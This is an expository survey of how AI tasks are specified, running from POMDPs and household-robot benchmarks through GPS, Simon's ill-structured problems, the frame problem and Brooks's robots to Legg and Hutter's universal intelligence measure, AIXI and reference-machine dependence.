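# Task specification for general AI research in complex and partly unknowable environments

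## What a task specification contains and what it leaves out

In artificial intelligence, a task specification is the written or coded description of what a system should do and the setting in which it should do it. The specification for chess is short, and a programmer can code all of it: the opening position, the legal moves and the meaning of checkmate. Housework, scientific research and office jobs have no such rulebook, yet researchers who want to build general-purpose systems still need tasks on which to train and judge them. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) write in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* that a general system has to handle tasks that are "largely unknown at design time". Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to get around this difficulty with hand-written puzzles, mathematical averages over every possible world, video games, human judgements, simulated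 houses and real jobs.

### Agent, environment and task

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The agent is the part that learns and decides. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions affect and that determines what it observes next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and joints. This boundary does not depend on what the agent knows. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still find the task hard, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it.

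The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the agent, such as a camera image. An action is anything the agent can choose to do. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the agent is trained to increase that number.

The standard way to put these pieces together is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a list of six items, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). For a robot in a kitchen they would be:

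- S, the set of possible states: every combination of where the mugs, pans and crumbs might be.
- A, the set of actions, such as gripping, lifting or rolling forward.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These are the dynamics.
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω, the set of possible observations.
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o once action a has led to state s′.

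"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects what happens next. For example, if a pan has been on the hob for twenty minutes, the state must include its temperature.

Two things are missing from the list. One is a starting point, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supply as a probability distribution over first states. The other is variety, since six items describe one problem and a general agent faces many. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives each environment a label e and each task a label g, and looks for the single policy π that maximises

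E over (e, g) of [ r_g(s₀, a₀) + r_g(s₁, a₁) + … ]

Here r_g is the reward function for task g, s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action, and E is the average over a task distribution, which is a set of tasks, each with a probability of being drawn. A policy that is excellent under one distribution may be useless under another.

Training or scoring a system requires six things: start conditions, actions, observations, dynamics, a success test and a task distribution. A specification doesn't have to spell out all six. For a robot in a real kitchen, for example, physics supplies the dynamics. The drawback, as Zhu points out, is that many real situations cannot be reset to the same starting conditions for a second try.

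Hartmann and Koller (2024), in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, found that some benchmarks test success by inspecting the final state, some by comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer, and others by comparing its steps with a human's. Comparing steps penalises an agent that reaches the same result by a different route. Requests such as downloading a funny joke have no objective test, so a person or another model has to judge the result. The wording of the goal also matters, since "checkmate the king" describes the state to reach, whereas "win the game" leaves the agent to find out what counts as winning.

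Researchers do not agree on where the environment stops and the task begins. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts the reward function as part of the environment. *CompoWorld* (2026) leaves it out and uses a program to check the final outcome. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a "task" is whatever setting stays fixed for one run, which could be just the layout of a maze. The definitions here closely follow those of Thórisson and colleagues. A task is a goal assigned to an agent in an environment, including how the goal is communicated and how success is judged. A task together with its environment is a task-environment, and a task specification is the description of that pair.

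### Training and evaluation

Training and evaluation use the same parts for different purposes. During training, the agent acts and receives a number, and a learning algorithm makes the choices that led to high numbers more likely. During evaluation, the policy usually stays fixed and the number is used as a score. Many environments that now train language-model agents, with tool calls and automatic checks, serve both purposes.

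A score can define success clearly and still be hard to learn from. In chess, the result comes only once, at the end of the game, which gives a beginner little to learn from. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against adding points for captured pieces, because the agent may learn to take pieces even if it loses the game.

Training can also draw on information that is unavailable during evaluation or use. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests household robots in simulated homes. To produce extra training demonstrations, it lets a coding agent read the simulator's full state, including the exact position of every object. A robot under evaluation gets only three camera feeds, readings from its own joints, a map that fills in as it explores, and some text. In the open-ended scenarios, only the evaluator sees the list of jobs to do. *PABU* (2026), a paper on language-model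 agents, assumes that an agent in use sees neither the hidden state nor the reward.

Thórisson and colleagues argue that an experimenter must hold the task and the environment constant to attribute a difference in scores to the agents. This is easy in a simulator but not in a home or office.

The most important difference is in the tasks. Generalisation is performance on tasks or environments that training did not use, and measuring it requires two separate sets. Kirk and colleagues take as their example Procgen, a suite of video games in which a program generates the levels. Agents train on 200 levels of a game and then face the full range. The survey defines the generalisation gap as

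GenGap(π) = average reward on training tasks − average reward on test tasks

An agent can have a small gap without being skilled. One that acts at random does equally badly on both sets, so its gap is about zero. The survey therefore recommends the gap only as a supplement to the test score.

*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for tidying simulated houses, released only 40 per cent of its objects for training. The baseline agent placed 30 per cent of familiar objects correctly and 23 per cent of unfamiliar ones. But the unfamiliar objects also came from the researchers' own catalogue, so the 23 per cent figure measures generalisation only to objects they had already thought of.

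### Complexity and unknowability

A specification can be incomplete because of complexity, when somebody could collect the relevant facts but there are too many to write down. It can also be incomplete because of unknowability, when nobody can have the facts in advance. The ill-structured problems that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon described in 1973 often involve both. Complexity and unknowability call for different remedies, and a single household chore can illustrate the difference between them.

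The instruction "tidy the kitchen" could apply to a kitchen with twenty movable objects, each of which could be in any of ten places, for a total of 10²⁰ arrangements. A computer that checked a billion arrangements every second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Recording whether each object is clean or dirty multiplies the total by about a million, and the description still leaves out the physics and doesn't define what counts as tidy.

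The number of arrangements exaggerates the problem. If the right place for each object does not depend on where the others are, a table with 20 × 10 = 200 yes-or-no entries settles all 10²⁰ arrangements. Much of the work of specifying a task is finding short descriptions like this. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), another benchmark of simulated household activities, writes each activity as two logical conditions, one that holds at the start and one that must hold at the end. Its successor, *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), covers 1,000 activities with definitions from members of the public, down to the temperature at which an apple counts as cooked. Kant and colleagues built a similar but much larger table by asking 372 people where 268 kinds of object belong in 17 kinds of room. They collected ten opinions on every pairing of object and room, which took the participants 1,633 hours. More effort closes this kind of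 gap, or at least narrows it as far as the budget allows.

Deciding what to enter in the table is harder. *Housekeep* treats a place as correct when more than half of the annotators chose it. They agreed fairly well about tools and stationery, but much less about fruit, medicines and packaged food, because people keep these in different places. Hiring ten times as many annotators would give a more precise estimate of the majority view, but a robot would still lose points for putting the aspirin where its owner wants it if most annotators chose another place. *TidyBot* (2023) plans for one particular user, on the premise that no single plan can suit everyone. Asking the owner works for preferences the owner can state, but Hartmann and Koller note that users may be unable to put theirs into words at the outset. Some people discover their preferences when they see the robot put something in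 the wrong place.

Then there is the cupboard with its door shut. No amount of writing beforehand will tell the robot what is inside today. It can look, however, and it can reason about what it has not seen. The POMDP handles hidden state of this kind with a belief state, a probability for each state the world might be in. After each action a and observation o, the agent computes a new belief b′ from the old belief b:

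b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The belief update runs the old probabilities through the dynamics, gives more weight to the states that best explain the latest observation, and rescales the results to sum to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. An attempt to move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves the robot west, and a robot that meets a wall stays put. After one attempt to move east with no sight of the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such attempt, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is probably in square four, even though the squares it has observed look identical.

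The trick depends on T and O being right. The 1998 paper assumes "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics and a reward structure", but the designer of a kitchen robot starts with neither. With enough work, the designer could measure how a sticking drawer or a greasy handle behaves in one kitchen. But the robots will go to thousands of homes, and the designer cannot visit them all, so these details are unknowable for the product as a whole. Even in a single home, the measurements leave something out. Mao and colleagues photographed and measured a real room, rebuilt it in a simulator, and adjusted the physics until recorded robot movements had the same results in both. On matched open-ended chores, their coding agent still scored 8.7 out of 100 in simulation and 6.0 in the real room. Both scores are low, and visual clutter in the real room may account for part of the drop.

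Other people's behavior is harder to specify than a drawer's. Someone may take a mug out of the sink just as the gripper closes on it. Kirk and colleagues observe that other players can be treated mathematically as part of the dynamics, but T then has to include decisions a person has not made yet. *RobotAgentBench* includes tests in which a human hand moves a bottle or pushes the coffee machine mid-task, but its designers chose those disturbances in advance. With more effort they could list more disturbances, but the list would still not cover everything a housemate might do.

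Finally, a task specification leaves out requests that nobody foresaw. The owner of a tidying robot, for example, may want help with a burst pipe. Designers can widen the task distribution, which may well produce more adaptable agents, but they cannot sample from a category of tasks that nobody has thought of. There is also no mathematical guarantee that practice on old tasks will carry over to new ones. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct families of tasks in which success on new members is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them. Expecting an agent to generalise therefore means assuming that new tasks will resemble the old ones in some useful way.

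Researchers can still build tidying benchmarks by deciding some of these matters themselves. For *RobotAgentBench*, they wrote down what the household wanted in a "household memory", a text the robot reads to learn where belongings go and how to sort the rubbish. The robot must work out which objects are out of place, and it earns partial credit for each one it handles. The best agent scored 20.7 out of 100 for tidying. Mao and colleagues report that agents often got stuck on one job and retried it repeatedly, so the score reflects clumsy execution at least as much as any difficulty in working out what to do.

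In *Housekeep*, a crowd's majority filled the gaps in the task specification. In an actual kitchen, the owner might fill them, or the robot as it looks around, or a model trained on other people's kitchens. Each approach to task specification since the 1950s has had to settle who or what fills such gaps.

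## Problems formalised by hand, 1957 to 1991

Early AI researchers filled the gaps in a task specification by hand, before the program started. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon did this with the General Problem Solver (GPS), which dates from 1957. They wanted a single program that could reason through many different problems, provided someone wrote each one down in the right form. One of these problems was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two people. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries get eaten.

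The computer scientist Saul Amarel found a compact way to write the puzzle down, which McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), repeats. Three digits give the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists five things that GPS needed before it could start. For this puzzle they might be:

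- A description of the solution, or a test for it: 000.
- Terms for describing the start, the goal and everything between: the three digits.
- Operators that change one state into another, with conditions for using them: one or two people row across, if the boat is on their side and nobody gets eaten as a result.
- Differences between states, with tests to detect them: people still on the starting bank, or a boat on the wrong side.
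- A table linking each difference to the operators that reduce it.

GPS compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference and looked up an operator to reduce it. If the operator's conditions did not hold, GPS made satisfying them a subgoal. The search in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle was small because a person had already left out almost everything about rivers, boats and people. The digits could be combined in only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 ways, and only 20 of those were safe. A designer who assumed that one person always returns the boat would have made the puzzle unsolvable, because the solution takes eleven crossings and on the sixth a missionary and a cannibal row back together.

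Other researchers met the same need by simplifying the world. A block world is a simulated tabletop holding a few blocks and other simple shapes. The best-known program to use one was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It carried out commands in ordinary English to move the blocks, and it could answer questions about what it had done. Simon points out that its planning component had a complete and accurate description of the blocks, so anything it proved about them was true. He therefore did not count such systems as robots, which have to keep correcting their model of a real environment.

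### Simon's six conditions

Simon's paper asks whether AI would need new kinds of mechanism for ill-structured problems, the ones whose goal, possible moves or success test nobody has fully defined at the start. He thought a formal definition of the opposite, a well-structured problem, was impossible. He offered six conditions instead, which a problem can meet to a greater or lesser extent:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
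2. At least one "problem space", meaning a way of representing the problem, can express the start, the goal and every other state the solver might reach or consider.
3. A problem space can also express the legal moves, along with any other moves the solver might consider.
4. One or more problem spaces can express everything the solver could learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of actions with complete accuracy.
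6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

What is practicable depends on the machine, so a problem can be well structured for one solver and ill structured for another. (Some later researchers made limited knowledge and resources the starting assumption of their designs.)

Finding a proof in formal logic is a less ideal case than it first appears. A mechanical proof checker satisfies the first condition, and the fifth does not apply because there is no outside world to predict. But the rules of inference fix only the legal moves, and a solver may also want to work backwards from unproved formulas. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because a mathematician might borrow the plan of an earlier proof or switch to a different representation, and nobody can list in advance every idea that might occur to the solver. The theorem provers of 1973 usually failed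 on difficult theorems. Simon suggests that what people call ingenuity generally means going outside the original problem space.

The rules of chess are short, and every position has a best move in principle, but no computer can search far enough to find it. Programs instead choose the move with the highest approximate score, which may still lose. The opponent may then do something unexpected, leaving the player with a new problem. Simon concludes that chess is well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game.

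Designing a house fails all the conditions to some degree. The client supplies a family size and a budget, and Simon says the architect will multiply the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. There is no definite test for a good design and no complete list of materials. The materials Simon mentions include Vermont marble, ice and camel hides. Drawings and scale models predict the real building only roughly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, though he presumably did not intend them to.

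Simon concluded that the world hardly ever presents anyone with a well-structured problem. Problems become well structured when someone prepares them for a solver, and much of the effort goes into that preparation. But he did not accept that preparation was the only real work. He and Newell had argued that if it were, a person given a series of similar puzzles would find only the first one difficult.

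### How a solver can prepare its own problem

Simon thought a machine could turn a vague request into drawings, as an architect does, by alternating between two processes. An architect asked for a house thinks of a floor plan and a structure. The structure needs a roof and utilities, and the utilities include a heating system. When the architect reaches the heating, memory or a handbook supplies the requirements, such as keeping the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. By then the problem is small and well structured, and the first process, a problem solver like GPS, could work on it. The second process, which Simon calls a recognition system, detects familiar features in the design so far and retrieves further constraints, goals and options from a large memory.

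A robot could use its sensors in the same way. Its internal description of a room will always omit details and mispredict some effects of the robot's actions, but the robot can revise the description as it goes. At each moment it faces a well-structured problem, though the problem keeps changing.

When a problem is worked on piece by piece, a later decision can undo an earlier one, and a requirement that nothing brings to mind never gets checked. The order of work also affects the result, since an architect who begins with the facade will produce a different house from one who begins with the floor plan. Organisations have procedures for catching such conflicts. Simon quotes a 1923 account of British battleship design in which some fourteen navy departments worked on their own parts, then met around a table to argue out the incompatibilities.

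Simon inferred that ill-structured problems might differ from well-structured ones only in the amount of relevant knowledge. If so, existing mechanisms for solving well-structured problems should extend to ill-structured ones. He had little evidence for this forecast. He conceded that researchers had little experience of building large memories, and he left perception and language understanding outside the paper. The one modest start he could cite was a program he had written with John Hayes, which read simple puzzles in English and turned them into input for a solver like GPS.

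### What an action leaves unchanged, and what can stop it

Simon's recognition system would have to retrieve the right facts at the right moment. Researchers who tried to write common-sense knowledge in formal logic had difficulty even stating the facts.

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. The proof failed until they added that a person who looks up a number still has a telephone afterwards, and that the other person is still at home. In formal logic, a fact that is true before an action can't be presumed true afterwards unless a statement to that effect is included. A specification with n actions and m facts that can change may need up to n × m such statements, or 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 facts. This difficulty is known as the frame problem. One remedy is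 to list only what each action changes and presume that everything else stays the same. The list must still cover every change, including indirect ones. For example, carrying a tray across a kitchen also moves the cups on it.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to succeed. In McCarthy's example, a person crossing a river by rowboat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However long the list becomes, "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements". The missionaries and cannibals puzzle has the same weakness. McCarthy imagines a listener who proposes walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When the puzzler excludes bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter, and later objects to the official solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat.

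McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. Let P be a property, such as being a block, and let F(P) be the known facts about it. Then for any property Q:

if F(Q) holds and every Q is a P, then every P is a Q

Suppose the facts say only that x, y and z are blocks. If Q means "is x, y or z", it follows from the rule that there are no other blocks. Once someone adds that w is a block, this conclusion no longer follows. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this kind of reasoning, because adding a fact never invalidates a conclusion. For the rowboat, P means "prevents the boat from crossing". If the known facts don't imply a leak or a monster, a program may conclude that the boat is usable.

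The conclusion is only as reliable as the list of facts. By convention, a puzzle's text and common knowledge contain everything relevant, but McCarthy notes that a person at a real river should treat the same conclusion as a guess. Using probabilities does not solve this problem. The belief state of a POMDP, for example, gives a probability to each state on the designer's list, so no observation can make a sea monster more likely if the list omits it.

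### Using the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed doing without the internal description. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that looks again after each movement needs no statement about what stayed the same.

Rodney Brooks's robots ran several simple control layers at once, each connecting sensors to motors. In the first robot, Allen, the first layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger when the object was nearer. That was enough to keep it from bumping into people. A second layer picked a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third headed for distant places, while the first kept avoiding obstacles. A later robot, Herbert, wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from desks. Its object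 finder sent no signal to the arm when it found a can. The arm started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

These robots worked in offices that nobody had described to them, which GPS and SHRDLU could not have done. Herbert's designers still decided that it should collect soda cans, built a detector for can-like shapes and programmed 15 behaviors for the arm. They had moved much of the task specification from a written model to the choice of sensors and reflexes. Brooks acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to combine more than about a dozen behaviors productively, or how to automate the design of new ones. He hoped that methods that were robust on simple tasks would extend to sophisticated ones, and he pointed out that traditional AI relied on the hope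 that sophisticated methods would become robust.

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied to the wider movement to which Brooks belonged. They argue that Brooks's robots did use symbols, since they converted sonar readings into internal signals and processed them. The paper also describes a conventional program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between three pegs. The program stores no plan and no model of the pegs. It looks for the largest disk that is not yet in place, and if another disk blocks the way, it tries to move that one first. If someone rearranges the disks halfway through, the program carries on. So a symbolic program can also use the world as its model, although in this case a person had worked out beforehand which disks it should look for.

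A more practical limit to relying on the world is that much of it is out of sight. Vera and Simon cited Jill Larkin's observations of people making coffee. Of 100 errors, 70 occurred because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full. Vera and Simon also doubted that the approach would scale. Brooks had aimed for insect-level intelligence by 1990, and they knew of no report that he had reached it. Another group's similar indoor robots had failed badly outdoors. This is indirect evidence about Brooks's own machines, but it shows that success in real offices did not guarantee success in other real places.

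By then the two camps disagreed less than their slogans suggested. In 1991 Brooks reported in *New Approaches to Robotics* that recent robots of this type used representations, plans and goals, though not in the traditional way. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of the debate, quotes his later clarification that a robot may have "partial models of the world". Another reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted the case for real environments but proposed using operating systems and databases, where experiments are much cheaper than with robots.

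### Small worlds and large ones

Some critics believe that engineering cannot close the gap between prepared problems and the real world. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, distinguishes small worlds from large ones, terms he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. An algorithm operates in a small world of code and formatted data, where every problem has a starting state, a target and a finite set of possible computations. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to define their problems before they can solve them. Jaeger argues that an algorithm cannot define its own problems, because it would have to search for the relevant facts, and setting the boundaries of that search already requires a decision about what is relevant. He regards this as a generalised frame problem. In his view, organisms escape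 it because they have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things matter to them, and even a bacterium can tell food from poison.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by counting what people contribute. He lists 17 human contributions to language models, including the training data, the network's design, the choice of problems and the prompt, and only one contribution by the machine, the adjustment of parameters. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". One of his examples is a neural network built for Bongard problems, in which a solver sees two groups of six drawings and must say what distinguishes them. The network did passably well in 2018, after its developer had reduced the task to choosing which of two images matched a group and had trained the network on a million images made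 from 24 basic drawing units. Roitblat credits most of the intelligence to the developer.

Simon had already accepted much of this, since he thought that people prepare almost every well-structured problem, but he drew a different conclusion. He wrote that human beings also perceive the world through concepts they already have, which makes it seem tidier than it is. The bacterium's ability to recognise food likewise evolved before that particular bacterium had any problem to solve. If evolution can stop Jaeger's regress by supplying a rough sense of relevance, it is unclear why training could not. Jaeger would reply that an organism's goals are its own, whereas an algorithm's come from outside. That difference may matter a great deal for whether a machine is an agent in the biological sense, but it does not show that the machine is unable to work on a vague problem, since architects do so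 when they design houses for other people.

Jaeger's paper also predicts that algorithms cannot compete with people on ill-defined problems and ambiguous information. By 2026 this looks wrong as a general rule. Someone can ask a language-model agent to "make a website for my bakery" without supplying any states or operators. The agent works out what such a site usually contains, writes the code, tests it and changes it when the owner complains. This is close to Simon's account of the architect, with training data in place of professional memory. People had to give GPS its five items again for each new kind of puzzle, but one trained model can handle millions of different requests. Roitblat's list fairly describes what people put into a model, but it leaves out how much they must add for the next task.

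Roitblat also predicted that current models could not solve "insight problems" with no known answer. Insight problems become easy only when the solver finds a new way to look at them. His example is a checkerboard with two opposite corners removed, which dominoes cannot cover because each domino covers one red and one black square and the missing corners are the same color. AI systems have since produced computer-checked proofs of conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction. However, mathematics meets Simon's first condition unusually well, since a machine can test the answer.

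There is no such test for housework or for the bakery's website. The website's success depends partly on wishes the owner may not have mentioned. If the bakery earns most of its money from wedding cakes and nothing in the request suggests them, the agent may deliver a site that passes all its own tests but has no way to order a wedding cake.

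## Scoring an agent across every computable environment, 2000 to 2015

People chose river crossings, block worlds and soda cans as test problems. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a theory that removes the need to choose by covering every environment that a computer program could simulate. These include chess, kitchens and infinitely many worlds that nobody has thought of. A single formula sets the weight of each environment.

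Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, turned the theory into a measure of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they condensed dozens of informal definitions into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then took the widest range they could, leaving out uncomputable environments because no computer could run them as tests. This may exclude nothing real, since a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics. Each environment also produces the rewards, so it is a complete task-environment.

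A single environment, however complicated, would not have been enough. Alexander (2019) proved in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that in any single environment without randomness, an agent that ignores everything it observes can match any other agent's score by repeating that agent's actions from memory.

### Weighting environments by the length of their programs

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. An IQ test question about what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 relies on the same principle. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives the first four numbers, followed by 58.

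They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will print them. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the definition also requires a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer.

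If K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect there, the agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 10 and 20 bits. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so the first counts 1,024 times as much as the second. Agent A does slightly better than agent B in the first environment but earns nothing in the second, where B does perfectly. Now suppose that the two complexities are swapped on another reference machine. The scores below use the smaller weight as the unit.

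| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the first environment | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reward in the second environment | 0 | 1 |
| Score on the original machine | 614.4 | 513 |
| Score on the other machine | 0.6 | 1,024.5 |

B's perfect result in the second environment adds one point on the original machine and 1,024 on the other, where B wins easily.

Legg and Hutter pointed out that changing the reference machine can shift complexities only by a limited amount. The new machine can run the old programs through a translation program, so no environment's complexity rises by more than the translator's length. Weights can still change greatly, because a ten-bit difference in complexity changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, and translators are usually much longer than ten bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent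 agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

### The agent at the top of the scale

Legg and Hutter could rank a few agents by reasoning alone. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can only play chess. A program that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations scores higher, since most environments have some regularity it can exploit. It fails in an environment that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down", because it does not record its own last move. Adding that memory raises the score, and so does looking two rewards ahead. Looking ahead helps in a playground where climbing the slide brings no reward but sliding down brings more than resting at the bottom.

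Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It starts with a list of all computable environments, each with its weight of 2^(−K). After every observation, it gives more weight to the environments in which that observation was likely. It works out the expected future reward of every possible course of action, averaged over the list, and takes the first step of the best one. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, since it tries something new whenever it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it loses by trying.

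This resembles the belief state of a POMDP, but the designer does not have to think of the possibilities. For example, AIXI's list includes a program that simulates a sea monster attacking the missionaries' rowboat.

No computer can run AIXI. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given output, and even if the complexities were known, the planning would take far too long. The environments AIXI considers also cannot include AIXI itself, which is a problem for any agent that is part of its environment. Legg and Hutter offered their formula as a definition, which a practical test could only approximate. The formula depends only on how much reward an agent earns, so a gigantic table of memorised answers would count as intelligent if it worked. François Chollet's later measure is instead based on how efficiently a system learns.

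### Tests made of random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated programs from random bits to avoid calculating complexity. A particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs appear more often. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over a large sample of these programs.

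Legg and Veness based their reference machine on BF, a programming language with eight instructions. Two move a pointer along a tape, two raise or lower the number under the pointer, two read and write, and two mark the start and end of a loop. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's past actions, and it then writes a reward and an observation. The test scales the reward to between −100 and +100.

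Some programs never finish, and no method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also ended the cycle whenever a program tried to write more output than it needed, so about 90 per cent of programs finished every cycle within the limit. The first bit of each program determined whether its rewards were reversed, turning gains into losses. An agent that acts at random has an average score of zero because its scores in the two versions cancel out.

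After 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. Random, which chooses its actions by chance.
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores what it observes.
3. Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), a version that also passes credit back to earlier actions.
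5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter runs MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, apparently because its more complicated model takes longer to learn, while the other agents stayed in the same order. Letting MC-AIXI run more simulations before each move consistently raised its score.

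The results hardly changed when Legg and Veness used more or fewer symbols, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, or raised the step limit. But these were small adjustments to the only machine they tried, which they described as a single data point. It is also hard to tell what the test measures. When Legg and Veness looked through some of the environments, they already could not understand many programs of about 30 symbols.

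Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a more elaborate test for people, animals and machines of any speed. An examiner could stop it at any time and get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run. The test would adapt to the examinee's level, so that a slow learner and a brilliant one would not waste their time on the same environments. To make complexity computable, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe limited the number of interactions and added a penalty for slow programs:

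complexity = program length + log(longest time taken to respond)

They also excluded environments where the agent's actions can stop affecting its reward. At every point, at least two courses of action must lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. Ordinary draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position where every move loses. The game would pass if losing in 45 moves earned more points than losing in 25.

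Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues later gave people and a simple Q-learning program a related test, using small environments with three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than the program, and suspect that the environments' simple random patterns suited algorithms better than humans. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would score especially high on universal intelligence, given that much of the human brain is specialised for the senses. If people don't score especially high, the measure may still describe generality across computable environments, but it is a poor guide to which agent could run a household.

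### How a reference machine can decide the result

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), Hibbard showed that one environment can dominate an agent's score. He described a reference machine that runs a favorite environment when its program is the single bit "1", and runs ordinary programs only if they follow a long row of zeros. The favorite therefore has a weight of one half, and the designer can make the combined weight of all the others as small as they like by adding zeros. With eleven zeros, that combined weight is less than 0.001. If the favorite is chess, Deep Blue scores about 0.5, close to the maximum, while an agent that can learn thousands of other games but always loses at chess scores less than 0.001.

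The most damaging results are in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). It proved that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. It also proved that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another.

Leike and Hutter's main proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of weights an agent initially gives to the possible environments, and here it comes from the reference machine. For the policy of doing nothing, for example, the proof uses an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent does nothing. The first time the agent does anything else, this environment gives zero reward forever, which they call going to hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of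 1/2 and multiplies all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

While the agent does nothing, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can therefore shift the balance between them, which stays at 1/(1 + ε) to ε/(1 + ε). Disobeying brings nothing if the threat is real and at most 1 if it is not, so

expected reward for disobeying ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε

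AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as it expects a reward greater than ε from doing nothing. If ε is 0.01, any expected reward above one per cent of the maximum is enough to keep it inactive, and it will never discover that the threat was false.

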